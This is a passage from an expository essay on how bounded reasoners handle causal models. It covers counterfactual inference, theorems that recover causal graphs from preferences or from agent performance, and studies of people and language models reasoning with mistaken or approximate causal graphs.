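Counterfactual questions are more complicated. Suppose that, in the garden with the rain sensor, the gardener finds the sprinkler off and the pavement dry. Would the pavement have been wet if the sprinkler had been on? She has to use what she saw to revise the probability of rain, then imagine the sprinkler on. The sprinkler being off makes rain more likely, but the dry pavement brings its probability down to 13%. With the sprinkler on, the pavement would certainly have been wet if it had rained, and would have been wet with probability 0.6 if it hadn't. The probability that it would have been wet is therefore 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.6, or about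 65%. If she had observed nothing that day, the probability of wet pavement with the sprinkler switched on would be 80%.

The standard method for computing counterfactuals is to build a twin network, which contains two copies of every variable that has causes in the model, one for what happened and one for the imagined case. Both copies depend on the same background factors, such as the weather, the wind and faults in the sensor. Han and colleagues prove that if the original network has treewidth w, the twin has treewidth at most 2w + 1. With yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, the largest table could grow from 2,048 entries to about 4.2 million, which is the square of 2,048. In their tests on random networks of 50 to 300 variables, the width always less than doubled and often grew much less. So if a reasoner can do ordinary inference in a network of small treewidth, it can usually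 compute counterfactuals too. But it needs a fully specified model, including the function that determines each variable and the probabilities of the background factors.

Someone with less complete knowledge might have some beliefs about probabilities and effects and want to know whether those beliefs are consistent, or what follows from them. For example, they might know how smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer are correlated, make some assumptions about which causes which, and ask whether it follows that smoking raises the risk of cancer. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, find that such questions are no harder than the corresponding questions about probabilities alone.

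Their proof translates causal questions into probabilistic ones. It describes how every variable would turn out under each intervention the question mentions, and treats each complete description as an ordinary event with its own probability. Of the vast number of possible descriptions, only a few need positive probability, for the same reason that 51 combinations were enough for the gardener's fifty opinions. If the statements only compare and add probabilities, both the causal and the probabilistic problems are as hard as satisfiability. If the statements can also include conditional probabilities or products, both problems fall in the same class, which appears to be harder.

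This equality depends on the notation. The languages that Mossé and colleagues study have no summation sign, so a sum over the values of twenty variables can take a million terms to write out, and the work needed to answer such a long question looks modest relative to its length. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) allows a summation sign. For statements that add probabilities but don't multiply them, questions about interventions are then harder than questions about observations, and counterfactual questions are harder still, on standard assumptions about complexity. If the statements can also multiply probabilities, all three kinds of question are equally hard again, but much harder than without the summation sign.

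Bläser and colleagues find that fixing the graph without its tables never makes the consistency problem easier in general, and sometimes makes it harder, because each missing arrow is another constraint that a solution has to satisfy. Checking a statement against a network with all its tables filled in is much easier. This gives a bounded reasoner some reason to commit to one complete model even if it doubts the numbers.

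### Building only the part that is needed

Even a sparse graph of the whole world would be too large for a reasoner that is a small part of that world. One proposal is for the agent to store many small, reusable submodels and connect copies of them when a question comes up. The gardener could have one submodel of how paths get wet and use it for every path in the village.

A submodel can also call itself, like a routine in a computer program. The rule that n! = n × (n − 1)!, with 0! = 1, describes an endless chain of variables, each depending on the one before. To find 5!, the agent builds only the six variables from 0! to 5!. A model written this way is a kind of probabilistic program.

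Some of the savings introduce no error. If the gardener wants to know whether the pavement is wet and doesn't know whether it is slippery, she can ignore slipperiness, because the probabilities in each row of its table add up to 1. In general, she needs only the variables she is asking about, the ones she has observed, and the ancestors of both. She often needs even fewer to make a decision. For example, when she chooses between a hose and a watering can, she can ignore her pension because it will be the same either way.

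However, a variable's ancestors may go back indefinitely, so she has to stop somewhere and hope that the rest make little difference. Stopping early is often reasonable when the links are noisy. If the people passing the message were right only 80% of the time, each link would shrink the first person's influence on the probability to 60% of what it was, leaving less than 1% after ten links. But the links in an exact calculation aren't noisy, so starting the chain of factorials at 2 instead of 1 doubles every later value. The proposal is therefore more promising for noisy systems such as gardens than for mathematics. Even for ordinary causal models, its proponents consider how best to update a large one an open problem.

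An agent can also save work by storing answers it has already calculated, but these go out of date. In the garden with the timer, the pavement is wet with probability 32% and slippery with probability 25%. Suppose the gardener calculates these numbers and then sees that it's raining. She raises her probability of a wet pavement to 91%, but is interrupted before she updates her probability of a slippery one, which stays at 25%. She still believes that a wet pavement is slippery 75% of the time, so her probability of a slippery pavement should be at least 68%. No joint distribution is consistent with 91%, 25% and 75% together, so no network fits her current beliefs, even though she has a sound network in her head.

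The gardener could fix this in a few seconds, but in a large network she might never finish. The probability of a slippery pavement would then be a mathematical fact about her model that she hadn't worked out. She would be logically uncertain about what she was committed to believing, even if every variable in the model concerned the weather and the garden. We could count either the tables she has stored or the odds at which she would bet now as her beliefs. The tables match the graph perfectly, but the odds may not match any graph, and she has to go by the odds when she decides whether to wear boots.

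## Recovering a causal model from preferences and from performance

An observer can usually see what a gardener chooses, but not the tables she has stored. Two groups of theorems show how to recover a causal graph from choices. Representation theorems use her preferences to recover causal beliefs that would explain them, whether or not those beliefs are true. Performance theorems use how well an agent does at a range of tasks to recover facts about the environment itself. Both are relevant to whether a reasoner's expectations about interventions follow a graph.

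### Betting after an intervention

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among bets satisfy certain axioms acts as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every prize, and chose the bet with the highest expected utility. We can therefore infer the gardener's joint distribution from her bets, but a joint distribution doesn't determine the arrows in a causal graph.

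Schenone's *Causality* (2017) adds interventions to the things the agent can choose. She first picks a policy, which either sets each variable or leaves it alone, and then bets on the variables she left alone. Suppose a ticket costs 75p and pays £1 if the pavement is wet. In the garden with the rain sensor, she should refuse the ticket if she sees the sprinkler start by itself, because the pavement is then wet with probability 68%. If she switched the sprinkler on herself, the probability is 80% and she should buy the ticket.

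For the gardener, X causes Y if changing X changes how she bets on Y when every other variable is held fixed by intervention. Rain does not cause slipperiness in this sense, because it makes no difference to her bets once she has fixed whether the pavement is wet. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a diagram of her causal beliefs, but the diagram could still contain a loop or contradict her probabilities.

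Schenone assumes that after every policy she maximises expected utility and values money in the same way, and that she gives every combination of values some probability. The list of variables must also be complete, with no hidden common causes. Three axioms then connect her causal beliefs to her probabilities:

- In any set of variables, at least one has no cause within the set. This rules out loops.
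- Every cause is worth knowing about. Whichever of a variable's causes she has already observed or set, she would pay a little to learn the rest before betting on that variable.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, then once she knows the causes of both, learning one tells her nothing about the other.

Her preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when a directed acyclic graph represents them, and there is only one such graph. Its arrows run from cause to effect, and her beliefs have the independences it implies. Under a fourth axiom, once she knows the values of all of a variable's causes, it doesn't matter whether she observed those values or set them. If she satisfies this axiom too, her ordinary probabilities and the graph are enough to calculate what she expects from an intervention, as in Pearl's method.

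As printed, the axiom about variables that don't cause each other is too strong, because it applies even when the agent knows one of their common effects. If a timer runs the sprinkler and she sees a wet pavement, learning that the sprinkler was on should make her think rain less likely. The axiom presumably needs an exception for common effects.

Even with that repair, the theorem is less surprising than it may sound. This axiom is close to the Markov condition restated in terms of bets, so anyone who obeys it already meets most of the requirements for having a graph. Schenone offers the axioms as standards for an economist's statistical model and treats whether people meet them as a separate question.

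The theorem also excludes variables linked by definition. Any two of a car's speed, distance and travel time fix the third, so Schenone would leave speed out of the model. This advice is harder to apply to mathematical statements, because a bounded reasoner may not know which ones are linked.

### Preferences among actions

Halpern and Piermont's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* recovers more detail, in the form of structural equations that give each variable's value as a function of others. The paper's decision maker cares directly about the variables' values instead of betting on them. She compares actions that set some of the variables, including conditional actions such as "if it is dry, turn on the sprinkler; otherwise do nothing".

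In their example, the US Federal Reserve chooses between high and low interest rates. High rates keep inflation low, but they also reduce employment unless the economy is growing fast. To the Fed, high employment is worth 2 and high inflation is worth −1. Low rates are therefore worth 1 whether growth is fast or slow, while high rates are worth 2 if growth is fast and 0 if it is slow. If the Fed gives fast growth a probability of p, it expects 2p from high rates and 1 from low ones, so it prefers high rates only if p is above one half.

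The theorem goes from preferences to equations. Suppose that when growth is slow, the Fed is indifferent between raising rates and raising rates while also forcing employment down. The natural explanation is that it expects higher rates to push employment down anyway. It might also be indifferent because it doesn't care about employment, but then its beliefs about employment make no difference here. If the Fed's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are equations, probabilities for the background conditions and utilities for the outcomes such that it prefers one action to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Halpern and Piermont also characterise when the equations are unique.

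Ellis and Thysen (2021), like Schenone, define subjective causation through a lack of conditional independence. Alexander and Gilboa (2023) define it through a reduction in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Their approach is similar to the argument that the right graph gives the shortest description.

Recovering a causal model from preferences requires those preferences to be very coherent. Halpern and Piermont's first axiom compares two lists of actions that prescribe the same settings the same number of times, whatever the values of the variables. It rules out the decision maker considering every action in one list at least as good as its counterpart in the other, and some action strictly better. With three actions in each list, this already implies that her preferences cannot be cyclic.

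With one action in each list, it implies that she is indifferent between any two actions that always prescribe the same thing. For example, if φ is a long formula about the variables that can never be true, she has to be indifferent between doing nothing and the action "if φ, flood the garden; otherwise do nothing". She therefore has to recognise that φ can never be true, which can mean solving a hard satisfiability problem. A bounded gardener might sensibly pay to avoid the action, and the theorem then gives her no causal model, even if she understands sprinklers well.

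The representation also does not allow for doubt about the equations. The Fed can be unsure about growth, but it would know every causal relation if it learned all the background conditions. The gardener could treat whether her seeds germinate in the cold as an unknown background condition, but she could not handle doubt about which of two variables causes the other in this way.

### Success under interventions

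A graph recovered from an agent's preferences may be completely wrong about the world. Richens and Everitt (2024) start from good performance instead. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that an agent performing nearly optimally under a wide enough range of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the intuition with a thermostat. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room when it should warm it, and will cool it more as the room gets colder. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent would need to keep track of what causes what.

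In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the variables. Its regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy and that of its own. They assume that:

- There are finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and they include all common causes. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
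- The observer knows what the variables are and knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent makes a single decision, which does not affect any of the variables that influence its utility. Classifying an image usually qualifies, but steering a car does not.
- No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the variables.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with some function of that value, such as a constant or its opposite. The same must hold for random mixtures of these interventions, and when the experimenter hides some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which intervention is in force.
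- The environment isn't a finely tuned exception. For example, a variable might affect how widely the outcomes vary but not their average, and then changing it would never change the best decision. Such exceptions have probability zero if one draws the environment from any smooth distribution.

If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the graph and the probability tables for every variable that influences its utility, directly or indirectly. For small δ, the errors in the tables grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some arrows for weak effects. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

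### Two treatments

Levine explains the extraction using an agent that chooses between two treatments. For a numerical version, suppose a simulated patient has an infection that may have spread. Treatment A cures the patient only if the infection has spread, and treatment B only if it hasn't. The agent gets a utility of 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. It can't examine the patient, but it knows how the experimenter set up the simulation.

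The experimenter first gives the patient a weak immune system. The infection then spreads with some probability p. The agent chooses A, which shows only that p is at least 0.5. To measure p, the experimenter mixes in a second intervention, which stops the infection from spreading with probability 1 − q. The infection now spreads with probability q × p, so A is the better treatment when q × p is above 0.5. If the agent switches from B to A at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

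If the patient has a strong immune system, the agent chooses B, so the experimenter mixes in an intervention that forces the infection to spread. The same calculation works when the experimenter does not intervene on the immune system.

| Immune system | Mixed with | Agent switches at | Probability of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to weak | Stopping the spread | q = 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Set to strong | Forcing the spread | q = 0.714 | 0.30 |
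| Left alone | Forcing the spread | q = 0.833 | 0.40 |

Because 0.80 and 0.30 differ, there is an arrow from the immune system to the spread of the infection. Since 0.40 = 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30, 20% of patients have weak immune systems. The observer has now recovered the whole graph, with its tables, from a single kind of decision, even though the immune system affects the agent's utility only through the infection.

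These conclusions depend on the assumptions. The 20% figure would be wrong if some hidden cause, such as age, affected both the immune system and the infection. The observer also has to know the utility function. If the agent thought a cure by A was worth only two-thirds as much as a cure by B, the switch at q = 0.625 would mean that p was 0.96 rather than 0.8.

If the agent has some regret, the observer can estimate p less precisely. An agent whose regret can be as high as 0.1 might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 73% to 89%. The observer could miss an intervention that changed the probability of spread by two points. The calculation also assumes that the observer can find the switch point exactly. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments it would take if each one revealed only one choice, drawn at random from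 the agent's policy.

The theorem limits what training can achieve. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent trained only on passive records of two correlated variables isn't guaranteed to adapt to interventions on both without further assumptions about how the data arose. To adapt well, it would have to know which variable causes the other, and it generally can't learn that from the records alone.

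### Agents that pursue long goals

The thermostat and the doctor had to cope with a changed environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. The agent's actions can now affect the environment, which has finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability.

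A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the tap, then open it", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must never randomise and, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

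√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot has a sticky valve that opens with probability P each time the robot turns it. An observer offers the robot a choice between two goals, having the valve open at most k times in 100 turns or having it open more than k times. The robot's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. A good robot pursues the likelier result, so as k increases, it switches from the second goal to the first at about k = 100P.

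Each turn adds two sub-goals, turning the valve and getting the required result, and the opening action adds one more, for a total depth of 201. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0, the bound is 0.05, which equals the standard error of the proportion of heads in 100 coin tosses. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate needs a depth of 2,001 to guarantee the same accuracy. Rare events are harder to recover. If the valve opens 1% of the time, the bound at depth 201 is about one percentage point even for a perfect agent, so the observer might not be able to tell whether the agent knows that the valve ever opens.

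The theorem does not hold for an agent that cares only about the next step. Suppose the robot has two valves and wants one of them open now. It only needs to know which is likelier to open, so we can infer only that ranking from its choice, and either valve could still have any probability of opening. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all goals of this kind puts no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Longer goals provide a known scale for comparison, because we can calculate how likely "at most 50 openings out of 100" is for any given P. The random mixtures of interventions provided such a scale for the two treatments.

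Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents had learned to handle. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small environment.

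*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to partly observed environments. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half. In the valve example, the robot could toss a coin to choose between the two goals and then pursue its choice competently. It would succeed half the time whatever P is, which is always at least half the best possible rate, but we could learn nothing about the valve from its choices.

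Cifuentes also uses simpler goals. A goal such as "at most 50 openings out of 100" covers more than 10^29 different sequences of results, and one might doubt that any real agent would handle such goals well. The new proof needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences, and the error still shrinks, at a rate of (log n)/n.

A table of transition probabilities contains less causal information than a causal graph. It predicts the results of the agent's own actions, but if each state consists of two variables that change together, it usually doesn't show which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent could therefore have accurate expectations about the results of all its own actions, and none about what would happen if someone else changed one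 of the variables.

### Who supplies the variables

In all these theorems, someone other than the agent chooses the variables or states. Schenone suggests adding a variable for any cause the modeller suspects but cannot name. This helps with gaps in the list of variables, but the modeller still has to write the list.

The choice of variables affects which arrows appear in the graph. In the garden where a timer runs the sprinkler one day in seven, whatever the weather, there is no arrow between "it rains" and "the sprinkler runs". Another observer might replace "the sprinkler runs" with "the sprinkler suits the weather", which is true when the sprinkler runs on a dry day or stays off on a wet one. Rain raises the probability of this from 1/7 to 6/7, so there is an arrow from rain to the new variable. Both observers are right about the garden, and each could extract a graph in their own variables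 from a sufficiently competent agent. So the extracted graph doesn't show that the agent divides up the world in the same way as the observer.

The theorems about interventions also need variables that someone could set from outside. Someone might be able to set the state of a patient's immune system, at least in a simulation, but no one can set a digit of pi.

### Competence in place of coherence

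The performance theorems require the agent to do well, not to have coherent preferences or beliefs, but doing well may be just as hard for a bounded reasoner. Even an agent with the right graph and tables may be unable to finish the calculation that a good choice requires. If its regret is high as a result, the theorems guarantee nothing about its knowledge. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent might understand its environment and still fail because it plans badly, in which case their method could miss what it knows.

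They also describe a version that recovers the agent's own beliefs. If the agent does well by the standards of its own model of the environment, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. This requires much less coherence than Savage's axioms do, because the agent's choices only have to fit its model approximately. But it assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that agents have models.

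### When choices shape the evidence

Richens and Everitt assume that decisions don't affect the environment, mainly to simplify the proof, and they expect their theorem to extend to decisions that do. It is harder to explain how an agent that learns only from the results of its own choices would become so competent.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that is unsure which causal model is true, chooses the action that looks best, and updates on what it sees. In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. People breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor can see from this that something was wrong with his model. In another example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not otherwise rise. They have never missed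 a day, so the sunrise always confirms their belief.

Halpern and colleagues call this situation a steady state. The agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces evidence that its beliefs can explain, so it has no reason to change either. The tribe's preferences could be consistent, and a representation theorem would then attribute to the tribe a causal graph with an arrow from ritual to sunrise. The performance theorems don't apply, because the tribe gets up before dawn every day for no benefit and so isn't doing as well as it could. Skipping the ritual once would correct the tribe's belief, but given that belief, skipping it would seem a terrible risk.

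### Extracting a graph from an agent that doesn't store one

An agent that meets all the conditions may still contain nothing that looks like a graph. The agent with the two treatments could store just the three switch points, 0.625, 0.714 and 0.833, and which treatment to choose on either side of each. The observer can work out from these that a weak immune system raises the probability of spread from 30% to 80%, but no part of the agent needs to represent that probability. Levine stresses that the theorem leaves open how, or even whether, the model is represented inside the agent. Richens and colleagues likewise claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

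Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as informationally equivalent to a causal model, because each determines the other. This equivalence is weak for a bounded reasoner. A large number determines its prime factors, but someone who knows the number may have no practical way to find them. If we asked the treatment agent how the immune system affects the infection, it would first have to carry out the observer's calculation on itself.

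Memorising answers becomes impractical in larger environments. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions (leave it alone, reverse it, set it to yes or set it to no), so twenty variables allow about a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures. An agent with limited memory that responds well to all of them must generate its answers compactly. If the environment has a sparse causal graph, the agent could use that. But as with the twenty lamps, the most compact method need not be a sparse graph over the variables the observer chose.

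## People and language models with approximate or mistaken graphs

A gardener can know how often everything in her garden happens and still have the arrows wrong. The economist Ran Spiegler has worked out what such a person would believe. Spiegler (2014), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, describes an agent with a graph R, in a world with a true joint distribution p. The agent fills in each variable's table with the true frequencies, given that variable's parents in R, and multiplies the tables:

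p_R(x1, ..., xn) = p(x1 | R-parents of x1) × ... × p(xn | R-parents of xn)

Every table is accurate, so the agent's beliefs about observations go wrong only if R assumes an independence that doesn't hold. If R is fully connected, p_R equals p. If R has no arrows, the agent knows how often each thing happens but believes that all of them are independent of each other.

This agent passes the first test because the product is always a proper joint distribution. It also passes the test about interventions, since it predicts the results of its acts from R, though R may be the wrong graph.

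### A dieter who mistakes a symptom for a cause

In *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, Spiegler (2017) describes a dieter who can take a supplement each day. She is healthy with probability 0.5 whatever she does. A chemical in her blood reaches an abnormal level only when she is ill and has not taken the supplement, so the supplement only hides a sign of illness. The true graph is supplement → chemical ← health, but she believes supplement → chemical → health. A day of health is worth 1 to her and the supplement costs k, so she should never take it.

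Suppose she takes it on a fraction α of days. Her records show that the chemical level is always normal when she takes the supplement and normal half the time when she doesn't. They also show that she is never healthy when the level is abnormal. The level is normal on a fraction 0.5 + 0.5α of days, and these include all her healthy days, so the probability that she is healthy when the level is normal is

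0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5α) = 1 / (1 + α)

She combines these numbers along her chain. With the supplement, she expects to be healthy with probability 1 / (1 + α). Without it, she expects half that probability. She therefore thinks the supplement raises her chance of health by 1 / (2(1 + α)), when it makes no difference.

The size of this imaginary benefit depends on how often she takes the supplement. Suppose k is 0.4. If she never takes it, the benefit appears to be 0.5, so she should start. If she always takes it, a normal chemical level is only weak evidence about her health, the benefit appears to be 0.25, and she should stop. We can't find her best choice just by comparing the two acts, because her beliefs about them change with her habits.

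Spiegler's solution is a personal equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which every action the agent sometimes takes is best given the beliefs that the pattern produces. If the supplement costs k = 0.4, the dieter takes it on 25% of days in equilibrium, because its apparent benefit then equals its cost. In general, she takes it on a share α = (1 − 2k) / 2k of days when the cost is between 0.25 and 0.5. She always takes it if it costs less than 0.25 and never if it costs more than 0.5. Between those limits she wastes an average of αk = 0.5 − k per day, so a lower cost makes her worse off.

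The definition also requires the agent to make occasional mistakes. If the dieter always took the supplement, she would never see an abnormal level, so her data would not show how likely she was to be healthy with one.

At k = 0.4, these are the combinations to which she or the true distribution gives some probability:

| Supplement | Chemical | Health | True probability | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
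| No | Abnormal | Ill | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| No | Normal | Ill | 0 | 0.075 |
| No | Normal | Healthy | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| Yes | Normal | Ill | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| Yes | Normal | Healthy | 0.125 | 0.200 |

The dieter believes she is healthy on 80% of days with the supplement and 40% of days without it. These beliefs still give her the correct average, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Spiegler proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that an agent's average estimates are right for every true distribution exactly when its graph links every pair of variables that it treats as causes of a third. Her chain meets this condition because no variable in it has two causes, so she could check her forecasts against her average health and find nothing wrong.

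A cruder graph would serve the dieter better. If she left out the chemical and drew only supplement → health, she would compare her health with and without the supplement directly and, given enough data, see no difference. Some mistaken graphs also don't require an equilibrium. Spiegler shows that, when an agent observes nothing before it acts, its beliefs about the results of an act don't depend on how often it performs the act if each variable without an arrow from the act really is independent of the act, given that variable's parents in R. The dieter's original graph fails this condition because, on days when the chemical is normal, her health is correlated with whether she took the supplement.

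The errors can be large. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) surveys this research along with the psychology of causal reasoning. It describes a result by Kfir Eliaz and colleagues about a researcher who fits the chain salt → blood pressure → longevity to normally distributed data. Even if salt and longevity are uncorrelated, the chain can imply a correlation as high as 0.5. The researcher can bring this correlation as close to 1 as they like by choosing a long enough series of intermediate markers.

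### Beliefs built from incomplete records

The dieter could discover her mistake by comparing days with the supplement to days without it. Spiegler suggests that she may look only for correlations that her graph leads her to expect, or that she may lack the data. Suppose one large set of records covers the supplement and the chemical, another covers the chemical and health, and no record covers all three. When a record doesn't mention health, she fills the gap with a random draw from the records that have the same chemical level. She fills in missing supplement entries in the same way. Both parts of the completed data then have the distribution

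p(supplement) × p(chemical | supplement) × p(health | chemical)

This is the product formula for her chain, though she need not have started with a graph at all.

Spiegler extends the procedure to any number of data sets, which the agent joins one at a time, each time choosing the set that shares the most variables with those already joined. The procedure always works if the sets can be ordered so that the variables each set shares with the earlier ones all appear in a single earlier set. The completed data then fit a graph in which any two parents of a variable are linked to each other. If no such order exists, the procedure runs into a contradiction for some true distributions. In the dieter's case, a third set of records covering the supplement and health would cause a contradiction, because the two are uncorrelated in the real records but correlated in the completed ones. In *Data Monkeys*,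 Spiegler (2017) considers an analyst who completes data in this way for users who can't tell the real entries from the invented ones.

This lets a bounded reasoner form beliefs that fit a sparse network, so it can pass the second test. But it doesn't determine which way the causal arrows point. The completed data fit the reversed chain and the fork just as well, so the dieter still has to assume that the supplement affects the chemical and the chemical affects her health.

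### Giving up a graph

The dieter keeps changing the numbers in her causal graph but never questions its arrows. Halpern and colleagues allow agents to revise both. If their agent sees something that is impossible under every causal model it is considering, it switches to a fallback set of beliefs.

The colonial governor with the cobra problem expects a payoff of −1 from the bounty and −2 from doing nothing. He offers the bounty and gets −5, an outcome he thought impossible. He then adopts a model in which people breed cobras, and he withdraws the bounty. However, the modeller gave him this fallback model. Halpern and colleagues say that the fallback beliefs describe how the agent would react, and that the agent need not hold them consciously or foresee the switch. The theory therefore does not explain how a surprised person comes up with the idea of cobra farms.

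This kind of revision wouldn't correct the graph of a dieter who considered only her own model. The table above gives a positive probability to everything that can happen to her, so no single day would rule out her graph. The evidence against it is that a combination she expects on 7.5% of days never occurs, and she would notice this only if she compared her model with some alternative.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent settles on one act if nothing in her environment is random and the true model is among those she can consider, including as a fallback. She may still settle on a false belief, as the tribe with the sunrise ritual does. With randomness, she may never settle. In one of their examples, an agent can choose left or right. On one model, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, while on the other the numbers are reversed. Left and right each actually succeed 50% of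 the time. While she chooses right, she succeeds about half the time, as the second model predicts, so she comes to trust that model and switches to left. Left also succeeds about half the time, as the first model predicts, so she switches back. She keeps switching forever because no run of successes and failures rules out either model.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its list of models is incomplete. It assigns each act a probability of revealing something unforeseen and puts a value on such a discovery. It will sometimes try an act that looks bad, but only if the acts it understands don't look much better. The tribe values a day with a sunrise at 9 and a day without one at 0, so it would skip the ritual only if it put a high enough probability or value on a discovery to risk losing the sunrise.

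### People who have been told the graph

Psychologists often tell people which variables cause which, then ask them for probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment, published by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann in 2017. Forty-eight undergraduates read stories about society, the weather or the economy. Some read, for example, that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Participants then used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how likely one variable in their story was to have a given value, given information about the others. The choice of story made no significant difference.

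The participants learned nothing about frequencies, so no answer was correct to the nearest point. But the graph is a collider, which has implications for how the answers should change:

- The effect should be more likely when more of its causes are present.
- If nobody knows whether the effect occurred, learning about one cause should not change the probability of the other. This follows from the Markov condition.
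- If the effect did occur, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely. Psychologists call this explaining away, and it is what happens when someone sees a wet pavement and learns that the sprinkler was on.

The participants followed the first rule but broke the second by judging each cause more likely when the other was present. They followed the third only weakly. Given the effect, they judged a cause about 10 points more likely when the other cause was absent than when it was present.

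We can judge whether 10 points is too little by using the networks that Dettki and colleagues fitted to the participants' answers. A network with the average of the fitted settings would show a difference of about 18 points. The comparison is rough because the answers of 48 people need not resemble those of one average person.

Some experiments do supply the probabilities. In a 1995 study that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, Michael Morris and Richard Larrick showed people an essay in favour of Fidel Castro. There was a 50% chance that the writer had been free to choose a side, and otherwise the side had been assigned at random. If half of all writers like Castro and those free to choose write what they think, a pro-Castro essay raises the probability that its writer likes him from 50% to 75%. Learning that the side was assigned should bring it back to 50%. The participants' belief fell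 significantly when they learned of the assignment. According to the survey, people in such experiments often explain away, but usually less than Bayes' rule requires.

People also violate the Markov condition in chains and forks. In 2014, Rehder described a chain to people and told them the value of the middle variable. They still thought the final effect was more likely when the first cause was present. Ambuehl and colleagues report that such violations persist with abstract variables and don't seem to result from time pressure.

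People do better in other settings. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants had to realise that holding the middle variable of a chain fixed blocks the first variable's influence, and about two thirds consistently chose the right causal model. The variables were abstract, and participants had enough data to be certain of the correlations. In a study of deterministic systems by Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer, people who knew the variable next to the target almost ignored the variable further back. So people can recognise what a chain or fork implies, but often fail to apply it to noisy, familiar events.

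The graph in the cover story therefore fails the second test as a description of what people believe, though a graph with more arrows or variables might pass.

### Three explanations

People may add causes that the experimenter left out. For example, someone who is told that jogging causes both fitness and weight loss may think that cycling does too. If she learns that a jogger isn't fit, she may conclude that he doesn't cycle and is therefore less likely to have lost weight. Her answer violates the Markov condition for the experimenter's graph but satisfies it for her own, which includes cycling.

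In 2013, Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman tested how people judge pairs of effects of a single cause. In one example, people in Africa wear sunglasses and long sleeves, and participants were told either that both protected against the sun or that the sleeves protected against malaria. When the two effects had the same mechanism, learning that one was absent lowered the judged probability of the other from 75.8 to 66.5, even though participants knew the cause was present. When the mechanisms differed, the probability fell from 75.1 to 72.0. A shared mechanism that might fail would explain most of the larger drop, but not the 3.1-point drop that remained when the mechanisms differed.

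Weak explaining away could also occur because the two causes in a collider share a hidden cause. The presence of one cause would then make the other more likely because of their shared origin, and less likely because the first already explains the effect. These two influences would partly cancel. But this kind of explanation can fit almost anything, since any coherent set of dependences fits some larger graph. It is more convincing when people mention the extra causes themselves. In a 2026 study by Ng and colleagues, participants saw data in which patients recovered equally often with and without a medicine. Some thought the medicine worked, and participants spontaneously assumed that the untreated patients had stronger immune systems or milder illnesses.

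Zachary Davis and Rehder proposed in 2020 that people estimate probabilities by imagining possible states of the causal system. Their model, the mutation sampler, starts from a simple state, such as everything present or everything absent, and changes one variable at a time, favouring changes that lead to more likely states. A long enough run visits each state in proportion to its probability in the network, but a run with too few samples visits states near the starting point too often.

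In a simplified version of the effect, two independent causes are each present half the time. Someone starts by imagining both present or both absent, with equal chances. At each later step, she picks one cause at random and tosses a coin to decide whether it is present. The causes always match in the first state and match half the time, on average, in later states, so if she imagines four states, they match in an average of 2.5. Across many such people, the first cause is present in 62.5% of the imagined states with the second cause and 37.5% of those without it. If each person imagines forty states, the first figure falls to about 51%.

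On this account, people could pass the fourth test while failing the second. They would have the right graph and compute with it, but stop too soon to get the answers it implies. This is plausible for bounded reasoners because exact inference can be hard. Time pressure would probably make such errors worse, but the survey finds little sign that it causes them, though people might stop early even when they have plenty of time.

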